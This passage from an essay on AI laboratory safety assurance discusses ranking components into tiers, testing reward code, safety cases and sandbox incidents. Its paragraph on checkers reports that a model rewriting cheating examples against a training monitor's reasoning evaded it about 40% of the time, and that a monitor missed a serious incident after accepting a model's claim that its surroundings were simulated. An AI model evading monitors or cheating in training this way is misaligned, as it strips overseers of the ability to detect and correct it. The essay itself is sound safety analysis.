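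Testing the small component on the software it will use partly answers this objection. If a compiler bug reverses the order of the two test texts, the test fails even though the reward code is correct. Rare faults can still get through, as the torch.sum fault did at OpenAI. For the most dangerous failures, a laboratory can run the component and its guard on separate software, so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

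Components that work well separately can be unsafe together, as Brundage and colleagues warn auditors. Aviation regulators take the same view. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, on similar grounds. They argue that a separate case for one stage of development, such as pretraining, leaves out how the stages affect each other.

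The sandbox incidents show that the ratings in the table can change from one configuration to another. Anthropic had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do, which was reasonable as long as the sandbox was sealed. It later found that the classifiers it ships with one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Switching off this safeguard therefore made the network setting far more important. A laboratory should review the ratings whenever it removes a layer of protection.

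Checkers need the same scrutiny, because the laboratory relies on them to find failures elsewhere. Anthropic tested the monitor that checks its training for cheating and found that it reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic examples. Plumbline lacks this kind of measured detection rate. But when an AI model could repeatedly rewrite some of the detected examples and read the monitor's reasoning between attempts, about 40% of the rewritten examples escaped a severe rating. A newer monitor also failed to flag the most serious of the 2026 incidents, because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

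### A tier can become an excuse

Once a laboratory has labelled some components as critical, its engineers may stop worrying about the others. Anthropic's experience illustrates this risk. In spring 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict conditions for their return. Anthropic later wrote that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. It had protected its most obvious assets well, but the failure came from an area that had seemed less urgent.

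Small components are the easiest to test and document, so a laboratory may be tempted to put them first. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what is most risky. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", where the documents confirm what everyone had already decided. A laboratory could certify a dozen trivial scripts and report that its first tier was complete. Size should therefore influence only the choice of method. A large component whose errors could cause serious harm and are unlikely to be detected belongs in the first tier even if nobody knows how to specify it, and the laboratory should record the missing specification as an open problem.

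The second tier also needs a minimum standard. Bloomfield and Rushby say that trust in any system requires basic quality procedures and configuration management, so that people know which system the evidence is about. For an AI laboratory, this means keeping change records like ByteDance's for every component, including the unimportant ones. If a serious fault appears in a second-tier component, the laboratory can move that component to the first tier.

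Such a ranking only works if the laboratory keeps revising it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, acknowledge that many people see traditional assurance as slow, costly and a brake on innovation. They propose making it more rigorous and continuous, with new evidence added as a system changes. A laboratory could follow this advice by reviewing its tiers after every incident and before every major training run. Reports from other companies should also prompt a review, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own sandboxes.
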